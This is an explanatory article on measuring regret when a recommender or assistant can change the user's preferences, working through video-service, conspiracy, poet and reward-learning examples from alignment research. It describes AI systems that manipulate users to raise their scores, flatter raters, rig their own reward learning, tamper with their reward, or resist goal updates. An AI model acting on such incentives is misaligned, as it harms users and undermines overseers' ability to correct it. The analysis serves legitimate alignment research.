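# Measuring AI performance when the AI can change the preferences it is judged by

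## What regret measures and what it holds fixed

Regret measures how much worse a decision-maker did than it could have done. Machine learning researchers use it to score systems that repeatedly make choices on someone's behalf, such as a video service that picks what to show next or a chatbot that picks among possible replies. They add up what the system's choices were worth to the user, then subtract that total from what some other way of choosing would have been worth.

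Calculating regret requires a stable standard of worth and some idea of how the user would have behaved if the system had used the other way of choosing. A system that changes what its user wants can undermine both.

### Policies, rewards and comparators

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the world is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function R gives a number for how good the step was. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. A policy π gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

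The agent's goal is a large total reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write it as the expected sum of rewards over a set number of steps. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, let the steps run on without end and multiply the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Either way, call the expected total J(π) and the policy with the highest total π⋆. Then

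Regret(π) = J(π⋆) − J(π).

Because J(π⋆) is a constant, lowering regret and raising total reward are the same task, as *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. Regret also shows how far a total falls short of what was attainable, and without that a total of 19.5 means little. The policy whose total reward is used as the benchmark in the subtraction is called the comparator. The evaluator chooses it, and it may be the best policy of all or the best in a narrower class, such as policies that always take the same action.

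Much of the work on recommenders uses a simpler model, the bandit. In each round, the system picks one of several actions and sees the reward for that action only. Regret is the comparator's total reward over T rounds minus the system's.

A video service offers three kinds of video and has one user, Ana. An evening of cooking is worth 0.8 to her, news 0.5 and sport 0.2, and her tastes do not change. The service knows none of this, so it shows each kind for five evenings to find out, then shows cooking for fifteen more. Ana's total is 5 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) + 15 × 0.8 = 19.5. Thirty evenings of cooking would have totalled 24, so the regret is 4.5, all of it from the ten evenings of news and sport. If the service shows cooking for another 270 evenings, the regret stays at 4.5 and the average per evening drops from 0.15 to 0.015. Theorists look for this pattern, called sublinear regret, in which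 the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds and the average shrinks toward zero. Even with fixed tastes, regret depends on the comparator. Measured against thirty evenings of news, which total 15, the service's regret over the first thirty evenings is minus 4.5.

### When the reward is itself a guess

Nobody can read Ana's reward function directly, so developers estimate it. The main method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) divide into three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers that people wrote. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers and fit a reward model to these judgments, usually assuming that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards (a difference of 1 gives the higher-reward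 answer about a 73% chance of being preferred). Finally, they train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Many of these methods also treat each prompt as independent of the others, which leaves no room for an answer to affect the person who writes the next prompt.

The learned reward is a proxy, and training exploits its errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes a controlled experiment that Gao and colleagues ran in 2023. As training continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the score from a stronger "gold" reward model peaked and then fell.

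The distance between the learned and the true reward is a poor measure of the damage. Skalse and colleagues note that doubling every reward makes the distance large without changing the ranking of policies, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. Accuracy on a test set is not enough either, since optimisation takes the system into situations that the test set did not cover.

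Ana's case is a small example of the same thing. One estimate is 0.6 for cooking, 0.7 for news and 0.1 for sport, and none of these is off by more than 0.2. Because news has the highest estimate, the service shows it, and Ana loses 0.3 every evening, or 9 over thirty evenings. Another estimate is too low by 0.3 for all three kinds, but cooking still ranks highest, so the service shows cooking and Ana loses nothing.

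Regret captures this difference because it depends only on how much true reward the resulting choices lose. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) score each learned reward by taking the policy it selects and subtracting that policy's value from the value of the best policy, with both values measured under the true reward. Wang and colleagues also use regret in training, to guard against the largest regret under any reward close to the learned one. Their model reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for the same base method without the correction and 0.79 for a competing method that guarded against the lowest absolute value.

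All of this work assumes that there is one true reward function and that it stays put while the system runs.

### Drift

Tastes change, often for reasons unrelated to the system. Suppose that after the fifteenth evening Ana takes up running and loses interest in cooking. Sport is now worth 0.8 to her, cooking 0.2 and news still 0.5. A service that shows cooking every evening earns 12 in the first half of the month and 3 in the second, for a total of 15. Showing only sport or only news for all thirty evenings would also have earned 15. The service therefore has zero regret against the best fixed choice, although it spent the second half of the month showing Ana what she liked least.

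Rumi, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* that regret against a fixed comparator becomes "meaningless" when preferences evolve like this. Dynamic regret addresses this by letting the comparator change from round to round. For Ana, this comparator shows cooking and then sport and earns 24, so the service's regret is 9.

That 9 matches a general lower bound proved in *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026). The bound applies when a share f of users flip their preferences at some moment, swapping best for worst, while the system keeps using a reward model from before the flip. The system's expected regret is then at least f times the number of rounds since the flip times the average gap between the old favourite and the new one. With Ana as the only user, this is 1 × 15 × 0.6 = 9. *PEARL* also simulates such flips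 using ratings that 1,500 people gave to answers from 21 language models. At a moderate level of drift, models that never updated scored 0.480, below the 0.537 of a random pick.

If a moving comparator can change arbitrarily in every round, it can fit random noise in the outcomes, and no algorithm can keep regret against it sublinear. Theorists therefore state their guarantees in terms of how much the comparator, or the preferences behind it, changes.

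A result by Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, shows how well this can work. They describe each action by a list of features and the user by a list of weights θₜ, one per feature, which may differ in every round t. The expected reward is the sum of features times weights, and the comparator takes the best action under the current weights:

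Regret over T rounds = E[ Σₜ ( maxₐ ⟨a, θₜ⟩ − ⟨aₜ, θₜ⟩ ) ].

The total distance that θ travels is the path length P. Their method cuts time into blocks of B rounds, treats the weights as roughly constant within a block, and starts learning afresh in the next one. Longer blocks reduce the regret from relearning, which totals order T/√B, but increase the regret from stale estimates, which is of order B × P. The two are equal when B is about (T/P)^(2/3), and the regret is then of order T^(2/3) × P^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of features. For a given path length, eight times as many rounds halve the average regret. The method requires P, or a bound on it, in advance. No algorithm can improve on how this rate depends on T and P, beyond logarithmic factors.

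Hu and colleagues assume in their proof that the path of θ is settled before the first round and does not depend on what the system does. They allow the menu of actions to respond to the past, but not the person's preferences. For example, an advertisement that someone has already seen too often may drop off the list.

### Influence

Recommenders are a standard example of systems that break this condition. *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (2026) uses the term "endogenous nonstationarity" for settings where repeated recommendations change a user's hidden preferences and, through them, future rewards. *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* (2026) builds on a model by Clerici and colleagues in which the system's earlier choices transform the user's weights, so showing one item can make similar items less rewarding later (as with boredom) or more rewarding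 (as with an acquired taste). Both papers study how to learn efficiently in these settings, and the first proves regret of order √T for its model. Both define reward by the user's state at the time, so they judge the system by the user's current preferences, even when the system has changed them.

Return to Ana with her first tastes, and suppose now that five evenings of sport in a row make her a fan. From then on sport is worth 0.9 to her, news 0.5 and cooking 0.3. Left alone, she would have gone on preferring cooking. The service shows sport for all thirty evenings. By her tastes on each evening it earns 5 × 0.2 + 25 × 0.9 = 23.5. Its regret could be any of these:

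| Ana's tastes used as judge | Value of thirty evenings of sport | Comparator and its value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she began with | 6 | Cooking throughout: 24 | 18 |
| Those she ended with | 27 | Sport throughout: 27 | 0 |
| Those of each evening, as they in fact developed | 23.5 | Cooking for five evenings, then sport: 26.5 | 3 |
| Those of each evening, as they would have developed under the comparator | 23.5 | Cooking throughout: 24 | 0.5 |

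The first and second rows differ only in the preferences used to score the evenings. Ordinary regret scores everything by one set of preferences, and when tastes are fixed, there is no need to say which. Once the service has made Ana a fan, her old and new preferences give the same thirty evenings different scores, and the regret calculation doesn't determine which preferences to use.

The dynamic regret in the third row, which handled drift so well, has a different problem. Its comparator shows cooking for the first five evenings, then collects 0.9 an evening for sport from the sixth on. But if the service had done the same, Ana would not have been a fan by the sixth evening. She would have needed evenings six to ten to acquire the taste, and the total would have been 4 + 1 + 18 = 23. Dynamic regret therefore puts the service 3 points behind an alternative that would actually have scored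 half a point less.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, traced this fault to the definition. Let rₜ depend on every action so far, x₁ to xₜ. Their formula uses losses; put in terms of rewards, ordinary regret against a comparator that plays y₁, y₂ and so on is the expected value of

Σₜ [ rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ) − rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) ].

The comparator replaces only the current round's action and keeps the system's own history before it, so the user is still reacting to videos she would never have seen under the comparator. "This is not a feasible situation", they write. The flaw does no harm when rewards depend only on the current action, as they do when preferences are fixed or drift on their own.

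An MDP can fix this second fault. If the state includes Ana's condition, and the transition function correctly describes how videos change it, then J(π⋆) already counts the reactions that π⋆ would cause. The first fault remains because someone still has to write a reward function. If they base the reward on how Ana feels at each moment, they have chosen to judge the policy by her momentary self. Carroll and colleagues also point out that adding the person's changing state to the model does not settle what should count as optimal.

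The record of what happened also doesn't show the evaluator what changed Ana's preferences. It would contain the same thirty evenings of sport, with her ratings jumping from 0.2 to 0.9 after the fifth, whether the service or a World Cup made her a fan. If it was the World Cup, the third row is correct and the service did miss 3 points.

An evaluator who suspects influence has to settle several things before a regret figure means much. It makes sense to check first whether one policy is best under all the preferences the user could come to hold. If so, it doesn't matter which preferences are used to judge the AI. Carroll and colleagues gave this check an exact form with dynamic-reward MDPs, in which the reward function itself can change. If no single policy is best, the evaluator has to choose among Ana's preferences at the start, in the moment, at the end, and under conditions she never experienced.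 The evaluator also has to choose a comparator and decide whether to score it on the reactions that actually occurred or on those it would have produced itself, as the policy regret of Arora and colleagues does. The second option requires an estimate of how Ana's tastes would have developed if the service had behaved differently.

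## Testing whether the user's possible preferences agree on a best policy

The dynamic-reward MDP of Carroll and colleagues has a reward function for each set of preferences the user could hold, whereas an ordinary MDP has only one. An evaluator can therefore check whether the same policy is best under every one of these reward functions.

### The parts of a dynamic-reward MDP

The model has five parts:

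- S, the set of states of the world outside the user. For Ana's video service, the state could be the number of sport evenings she has just had in a row.
- Θ, the set of preference states θ that the user could be in. Ana has two, her first tastes and a fan's tastes.
- A, the set of actions: cooking, news or sport.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the transition function. It gives the joint probability of the next state and the next preference state. Influence enters the model here, because a fifth straight evening of sport moves θ from Ana's first tastes to a fan's.
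- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

An evaluator can score a step using a reward function whose θ differs from the user's θ at that step, so the score can reflect preferences that Ana no longer has or doesn't have yet.

A preference state covers beliefs and moods as well as lasting tastes. Carroll and colleagues think of R_θ as the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would return if applied to the person at that moment, and such methods pick up all of these together. The modeller can change how much disagreement there is by moving some of them into s. If hunger belongs to θ, a person before breakfast and the same person after it disagree about whether an assistant should serve breakfast. If hunger belongs to s, they no longer disagree, because one reward function can favour breakfast when the person is hungry and no breakfast when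 they are full. Beliefs are harder to move, since the modeller then has to decide whether an assistant may earn reward from a false belief.

### The test, applied to Bob

A policy π is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher value of

EU_θ(π) = E_π[ Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ].

Every step is evaluated with the same θ, even though the user's actual preferences may change along the way. The transition function represents those changes.

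A setting is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every preference state θ that the user could reach. A preference state is reachable if at least one policy gives it a nonzero probability at some step.

In the main example of Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. There is only one world state, so nothing but Bob changes. If the system influences him, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state or stays in it. He starts out natural. The rewards are:

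| Judge | System does nothing | System influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

The two values for doing nothing come from a twin example, about a woman called Diana, that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

The first step of the test is to list the preference states that Bob can reach. He starts in the natural state, and a single exposure moves him to the other, so the list includes both.

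The next step is to find the best policy under each set of rewards. Natural Bob's rewards give doing nothing 110 points more than influencing at every step, even when Bob is a conspiracy theorist, so the best policy under them never influences him. Influenced Bob's rewards give influencing 200 points more than doing nothing at every step, including the first, when Bob would still hate being influenced, so the best policy under them always influences him.

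Finally, look for a policy that is best by both. There is none, so the setting is normatively ambiguous.

Bob's case is quick to work out because the rewards depend only on the action. In general, each preference state defines a separate planning problem, and the evaluator has to solve all of them and compare the solutions.

Ana's case is ambiguous too, since her first tastes favour cooking every evening and a fan's tastes favour sport. But a change in tastes need not produce ambiguity. Suppose five evenings of sport had raised its worth to her only to 0.7 and left cooking at 0.8. Cooking throughout would then be best by both sets of tastes, and the evaluator could use it as the comparator without choosing between them. The regret of other policies would still depend on which tastes were used to measure it. A month of sport would fall 18 points short of a month of cooking by Ana's first tastes,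 but only 3 points short by her later ones.

One advantage of the test is that it doesn't compare the size of one self's rewards with another's. If all of influenced Bob's rewards were a thousand times larger, his favourite policy would be the same and the setting would be just as ambiguous. Adding natural Bob's rewards to influenced Bob's requires a common scale, and philosophers and economists have long disputed whether one exists.

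The test is also very strict. If even one reachable preference state slightly favors a different policy, the whole setting is ambiguous, and adding more preference states can never restore agreement. A social media feed could draw someone toward any number of hobbies, travel plans or political parties, so the test will almost always find such a system ambiguous. That result doesn't show whether the user's possible selves disagree about something serious or trivial.

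### Choosing a utility, and why a bigger state does not choose it

In an ambiguous setting, somebody has to decide what counts as good. Carroll and colleagues represent this choice as a utility function U(ξ), where the trajectory ξ is the full record of a run's states, preference states and actions. A policy is optimal with respect to U if it maximises the expected value of U(ξ). For example, U could score the whole run by natural Bob's rewards, or score each step by the rewards of whichever Bob is present.

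Carroll and colleagues prove that, once U is chosen, any dynamic-reward MDP has an equivalent standard MDP with the same optimal policies. In the standard MDP, the state contains the whole history so far, and the only reward is U(ξ), given at the last step. Changing preferences therefore require a choice of U, which the construction does not help with, but in principle they do not require a new kind of optimisation.

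Even when θ is part of the state, someone still has to write the reward function. During the step when the system first influences Bob, he goes from natural to conspiracy theorist. The reward function has to assign this step a single number, but Bob would rate it −100 by his preferences at the start and 100 by his preferences at the end. Most modellers would use the preference state at the start of the step, which amounts to choosing the U that scores by current preferences.

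Scoring by current preferences can favor a different policy even when all the possible preferences agree on which is best. Suppose five evenings of sport doubled the worth of everything to Ana, so that cooking rose to 1.6, news to 1 and sport to 0.4. Her tastes before and after the change both rank cooking every evening first. But if each evening is scored by her tastes that evening, a month of cooking totals 24, while five evenings of sport followed by twenty-five of cooking total 1 + 40 = 41. The system would score higher by first making her easier to please. Carroll and colleagues point out that scoring can depart from an agreed best policy in this way.

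### The same numbers with a different story

Bob's case doesn't establish that the natural preferences should always win, and Carroll and colleagues constructed Diana's case to show why. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energized, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energized, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants to be nudged even when she will be tired and won't welcome it.

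Diana's problem has the same states, actions, probabilities and rewards as Bob's, under different names. Many people would still want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. A rule that uses only the mathematical structure can't do both, because it must recommend the same thing in each case. The intuition about Diana can also be disputed. She has made it clear that she doesn't want to be bothered, so a trainer that nudges her anyway may be paternalistic.

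One objection is that the model is incomplete. Perhaps the system deceived Bob but gave Diana honest encouragement that she was free to ignore. If that difference matters, the rewards should reflect it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument relies partly on this incompleteness, but they doubt that anyone could elicit every morally relevant fact as a number, and they think it plausible that two situations that feel morally opposite would get similar ratings in practice. A developer who knows both stories can write a separate rule for each, but can't do the same for the thousands of situations a system will meet that nobody has described in advance.

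Another limitation is that the model's reward functions score actions and outcomes but not changes from one preference state to another, so natural Bob can't directly express an objection to being changed. Carroll and colleagues suggest an extension that would let him. It would distinguish some cases that now look identical, but it wouldn't always settle them, because influenced Bob might welcome the change that natural Bob objects to.

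### Influence relative to doing nothing

Normative ambiguity is a fact about the preferences a user could reach. It doesn't reveal what a particular system does to the user, and for that the evaluator needs something to compare the system with. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, which takes a "no operation" action at every step. The user's natural preference evolution is the probability distribution over sequences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on that results from this policy. A policy π influences the user if it produces a different distribution:

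P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction).

Influence in this sense is different from change. If a World Cup would have made Ana a sports fan on the sixth evening whatever the service did, the change is part of her natural preference evolution and the service has not influenced her. A system can also influence someone by keeping them the same. Suppose Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist but would return to his natural state if left alone. A system that keeps feeding him theories is influencing him, even though his views never change.

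An objective U creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for U influences the user. Whether the incentive exists depends on both the objective and the setting. For example, if Bob starts out natural, an objective that scores everything by natural Bob's rewards creates no influence incentive, but one that uses influenced Bob's rewards does.

The definition is narrow in that every best policy must influence the user. If two policies tie for best and only one influences the user, there is no influence incentive, although training may well produce that one. The definition is also broad, because it ignores whether the influence serves any purpose. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to shift people's preferences, this counts as an influence incentive. Earlier work by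 Everitt and colleagues used a narrower notion, in which an incentive exists only if being able to set the user's preferences directly would change the utility the agent could achieve. Several methods for removing such direct incentives relied on the assumption that accidental influence would be milder. Farquhar and colleagues formalized that assumption and found that it failed in their own simulated recommender. An evaluator who wants to catch harm from both direct incentives and accidental influence has reason to prefer the broad definition, although it also flags a good tutor or therapist.

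All of this assumes that one of the system's actions counts as doing nothing. Bob's system has an action with that name, but a recommender always has to show something. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a service can show a reader news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more reward at once but leaves the reader disillusioned with the service. Neither action is clearly inaction. Carroll and colleagues treat news as the default because a site that ranks by upvotes, such as Reddit, would probably show it, but they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. The choice matters a good deal, because showing clickbait counts as influencing the reader only if news is the baseline. If clickbait is the baseline, disillusionment is the natural course of events, and a service that shows only news is influencing the reader.

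A further problem is that "the system takes no action" and "there is no system" are separate baselines. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their job, an empty reply, a polite refusal and the chatbot never having existed might each lead them to a different choice. Similarly, Ana might go to bed early if she saw a blank screen, but if the service had never existed, she might have joined a rival that pushed sport even harder.

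Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction is hard to define in practice, but they still find the concept useful for theoretical analysis. They argue that developers should be more cautious about influence when nobody can say what inaction would mean. Researchers have tried to estimate no-system baselines for real recommenders, but the clarity of those estimates is limited by how clearly the baseline is defined.

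### Systems that steer their own reward learning

A system can also invalidate its score without changing anyone's preferences, by steering how it learns them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it. A learning process here is a rule that takes the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations and gives a probability to each candidate reward function R. The agent tries to score well by the reward function it ends up with.

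Such a process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the probability of each reward function, and the agent's history only provides evidence about those facts. If μ stands for a possible environment, then

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

A process is unriggable if, from any point onward, the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

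Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The reward function for becoming a banker is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the one for becoming a doctor gives 1.

Suppose the child knows that the parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one. Asking either parent reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child instead knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The process is then unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because the parents may disagree,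 and then the right career depends on whom the child asks rather than on any fact about the world.

Rigging can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every standard it is considering. In the earlier example of the child who knows what each parent will say, suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother. Asking her is then worse than asking the father under both reward functions: it scores 9 instead of 10 under the banker's, and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor's. The child still asks her, because she will say "banker", which leads to a score of 9, while the father will say "doctor", which leads to a score of 1.

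An agent may also prefer not to learn. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with money in one square, a stethoscope in another, and a penalty of 0.1 per move. In one version, both parents would say doctor if asked. Until it asked one of them, the agent gave each career equal weight, so it avoided both parents and took the money. It scored 4.9 under that equal weighting, but −0.1 under the doctor's reward function, which either parent would have taught it. Going straight for the stethoscope would have scored 0.9 under the doctor's reward function. An evaluator who used the agent's own learned standard would have rated the worse behaviour far above the better one.

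Being unriggable does not prevent all such errors. In the version with four equally likely families, the agent asked the father because he was closer, and scored 5.2 by its own measure. Armstrong and colleagues had designated the mother's answer as correct. By that standard, the agent scored 2.45, while an agent that walked farther to ask the mother scored 5.0.

Their remedy is to have the agent maximise the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy. They compare this to an instruction to pursue whatever goal people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what people would have written. The remedy makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but it requires a default policy, which brings back the difficulty of saying what the world would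 have been like without the system.

The two kinds of problem can occur separately. If a video service takes Ana's tastes from a questionnaire she completed before the service started, it can't influence what it learns, but it can still turn her into a sports fan who disagrees with her earlier answers. Another service that writes its own surveys can word them to bring out whichever answer is easiest to satisfy, even if its user's tastes never change and there is no normative ambiguity.

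Armstrong and colleagues observe that a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers who want to be able to correct a system's goals later therefore have to leave it some way to influence those corrections.

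## Judging by initial, current or final preferences

In a normatively ambiguous setting, the obvious candidates to do the scoring are the preferences that the user actually holds at some point while the system runs. Take a run of H steps, with θ₀ as the preference state at the start, θₜ as the one at step t and θ_H as the one after the last step. Carroll and colleagues define three objectives, and a system optimises one of them by maximising its expected value:

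- Initial preferences: Σₜ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- Current preferences: Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- Final preferences: Σₜ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The objectives differ only in the θ attached to the reward function. Developers rarely choose this θ on purpose. Standard training methods use a reward function with no θ, so when people give feedback determines which objective the system ends up with.

### Bob's score over three steps

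Bob's example shows how much can depend on that moment. He again starts out natural, rating inaction at 10 and influence at −100. Once influenced, he rates them at −100 and 100. We can compare two policies over three steps, scoring each by the preferences it produces.

If the system always influences Bob, he is natural at the first step and influenced at the second, at the third and at the end. His initial preferences give this −300, his current preferences give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and his final preferences give 300. If the system does nothing, Bob stays natural and the total is 30 whichever preferences do the scoring. Under each objective, one of these two policies is also the best of all possible policies, so the regrets follow by subtraction:

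| Preferences used | Always influence: total | Do nothing: total | Always influence: regret | Do nothing: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | −300 | 30 | 330 | 0 |
| Current | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Final | 300 | 30 | 0 | 270 |

If natural Bob valued inaction at 0 instead of 10, the pattern would be the same, with regrets of 300, 0 and 0 for always influencing him, and 0, 100 and 300 for doing nothing.

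Always influencing Bob is the worst possible policy by his initial preferences and the best by his current or final preferences. Judged by current preferences, the system loses 100 at the first exposure and gains 100 at every later step, once Bob's preferences have changed. Judged by final preferences, it gains 100 at the first exposure too, because influenced Bob approves of that exposure in retrospect. Influence is therefore the best policy by final preferences even over a single step, where it earns 100 and inaction earns 10.

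The regret of 270 for doing nothing is odd, because Bob ends that run natural and content with everything that happened. The regret comes from comparing his 30 with the 300 he would have reported if he had been influenced. If the Bob at the end of that run scored both policies, he would give inaction 30 and influence −300, so inaction would have no regret.

The comparison between the two Bobs also depends on the scale of their rewards. Suppose influenced Bob's rewards were divided by 20, to 5 for influence and −5 for inaction. He would still rank every policy the same way, but over three steps, doing nothing would now be best by all three objectives.

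### Current and final preferences

The case for using current preferences is that whoever lives through a moment should judge it. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning come close to using current preferences. They maximise total engagement, such as clicks, and each click depends on the user's preferences at the time. To predict clicks well, the system has to learn, at least implicitly, how the user's tastes change. Some tastes lead to more clicks than others, so the system can get more clicks by shifting the user toward those tastes.

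Someone committed to this objective could accept the result for Bob and argue that, if the reward values are right, perhaps the system ought to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that this argument requires two contested assumptions: that a person's welfare is a sum over moments, and that the rewards of one self can be compared with those of another self.

One attempted fix is for natural Bob to object more strongly when more steps are at stake, so that no later gain could outweigh his objection. But influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings, natural Bob could strengthen his objection again, and the ratings would never settle. Carroll and colleagues describe this as strategic voting between selves.

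Final preferences have the advantage of hindsight. A graduate may be better placed than a first-year student to say whether a hard first year was worth it. But judging by final preferences counts only the views a person holds after the system has changed them, whatever those views are.

RLHF resembles this objective, since people rate a chatbot's answer after reading it. The preference state θ includes beliefs, so an answer that persuades raters of something false changes θ before they rate it. Training can then reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. Sycophancy in chatbots fits this pattern.

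The match is loose because the rater is often not the eventual user, and reading one answer usually changes a person much less than Bob's conversion does. Carroll and colleagues also list RLHF under a separate objective that looks only one step ahead, since raters can judge a single reply without considering the rest of the relationship. They stress that all their comparisons with real training methods involve simplifications.

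### Initial preferences and lock-in

Scoring an AI system by the preferences the user had at the beginning seems a natural remedy, because the system can't raise its score by changing what the user wants later. Developers do something similar when they learn a reward model once and then train a system against it for a long time.

Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a reward model from a user called Charlie and then train the chatbot on long simulated conversations. If Charlie endorses unhealthy habits of thought when the developers collect his preferences, the trained chatbot will probably encourage those habits, even if he would have questioned them later.

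For Bob, the result depends on when the evaluation begins. If he starts out natural, the best policy leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep feeding him theories. If he then returned to his natural state by chance and asked the system to stop, the system would try to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. An evaluation that starts after someone has used a platform for years can therefore count preferences the platform has already influenced as the person's initial preferences.

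Relearning the reward model from time to time doesn't necessarily help. Bob will say he wants more conspiracy theories, and the new model will match the old one.

Lock-in can also mean preventing a change the user would have made without encouragement. Carroll and colleagues describe how this could happen in *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook and deliver soup together. Their imagined human player cares about the score but also enjoys some tasks more than others. The weight on enjoying onions is θ, and the weight on enjoying plates is 1 − θ. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway toward 1, while delivering a plate halves θ. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and adds 25 points to the score.

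Suppose the player begins with θ = 0, enjoying only plates, and notices that they could easily drop an onion into a pot as they walk through the kitchen. That would raise θ to one half, and they might then spend more time on onions, which are worth nothing beyond the score by their initial preferences. A robot partner that optimises initial preferences therefore has a reason to stand in the way, even when the onion would have helped the team. A robot that optimises current preferences instead blocks the plates until the player gives in and starts on the onions, because someone who enjoys only onions can get three points of enjoyment from each soup, while someone who enjoys only plates can get one.

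### The poet

A system judged by someone's initial preferences can also have a reason to push them away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He doesn't pursue this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

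If the assistant is judged by Derek's initial preferences, it should make him a poet and keep him one. He then gets a reward of −10 at every step by his current preferences, but the assistant continues because it is still judged by the preferences he had when he wanted to be a poet. The best policy would be the same if the −10 were −1,000 or any lower number, so there is no limit to how unhappy he could be in such an example.

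Judging by current preferences works better for Derek, since the assistant's best policy is then to leave him alone. Judging by final preferences leads to a stranger policy for any run longer than one step, which is to make him write until just before the end and then stop. He becomes ambitious again in time for the final judgment, and his ambitious preferences rate all that time spent as a poet highly.

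Another of their examples shows more plainly why judging by initial preferences fails. A man always drinks one unit of water a day less than his target. His target is two, so he drinks one, which gives him a reward of −1. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until his target is three, and then he drinks two. This is worth 0 by his old preferences, because it is exactly the amount he wanted, but −5 by his new ones, because he is still missing his target and is now anxious as well. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is a little implausible, but it shows clearly enough that the man drinks the amount he originally wanted only when he is in a state of mind he didn't originally have.

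So both objectives can fail. A system judged by current preferences can raise its score by changing what Bob wants, while one judged by initial preferences can ignore what Derek wants now.

### Updating the judge

An obvious compromise is to judge plans by the user's preferences at the time of planning, updating the standard as those preferences change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) proposes something similar for a different problem. It distinguishes the reward function that a designer intends from the one that is implemented. At step t the agent receives R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ describes the implemented function at that time, while the intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ*). An agent that maximises the reward it receives may find it easier to alter Θₜ than to do the task. For example, an agent that gets wireless updates from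 its manufacturer might write its own update that always awards the maximum reward.

Carroll and colleagues describe one form of the solution. At each step t, the agent chooses the action that begins the best plan according to

E[ Σ R_θₜ(s_τ, a_τ, s_τ₊₁) ], summed from τ = t to t + H − 1.

Everitt's method scores every future step in the plan by the same θₜ, whereas the current-preferences objective scores each step by the preferences the user will have by then. When planning under Everitt's method, the agent gains nothing by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because it scores the whole plan by natural Bob's preferences. At the next step, the agent makes a new plan with whatever θ it then finds.

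The agent also plans as if the current reward function will stay in use. If it foresaw that a later version of itself would pursue something else, it would have a reason to prevent the switch, for instance by resisting an update. Everitt and colleagues count preventing updates as tampering too.

In the examples of Carroll and colleagues, an assistant judged this way leaves natural Bob alone but keeps influenced Bob influenced. It still pushes Derek into poetry, but it stops once he hates being a poet, which is an improvement on judging him by his initial preferences forever. Updating the preferences used to judge the assistant limits how long the harm lasts, but doesn't make the assistant predict it.

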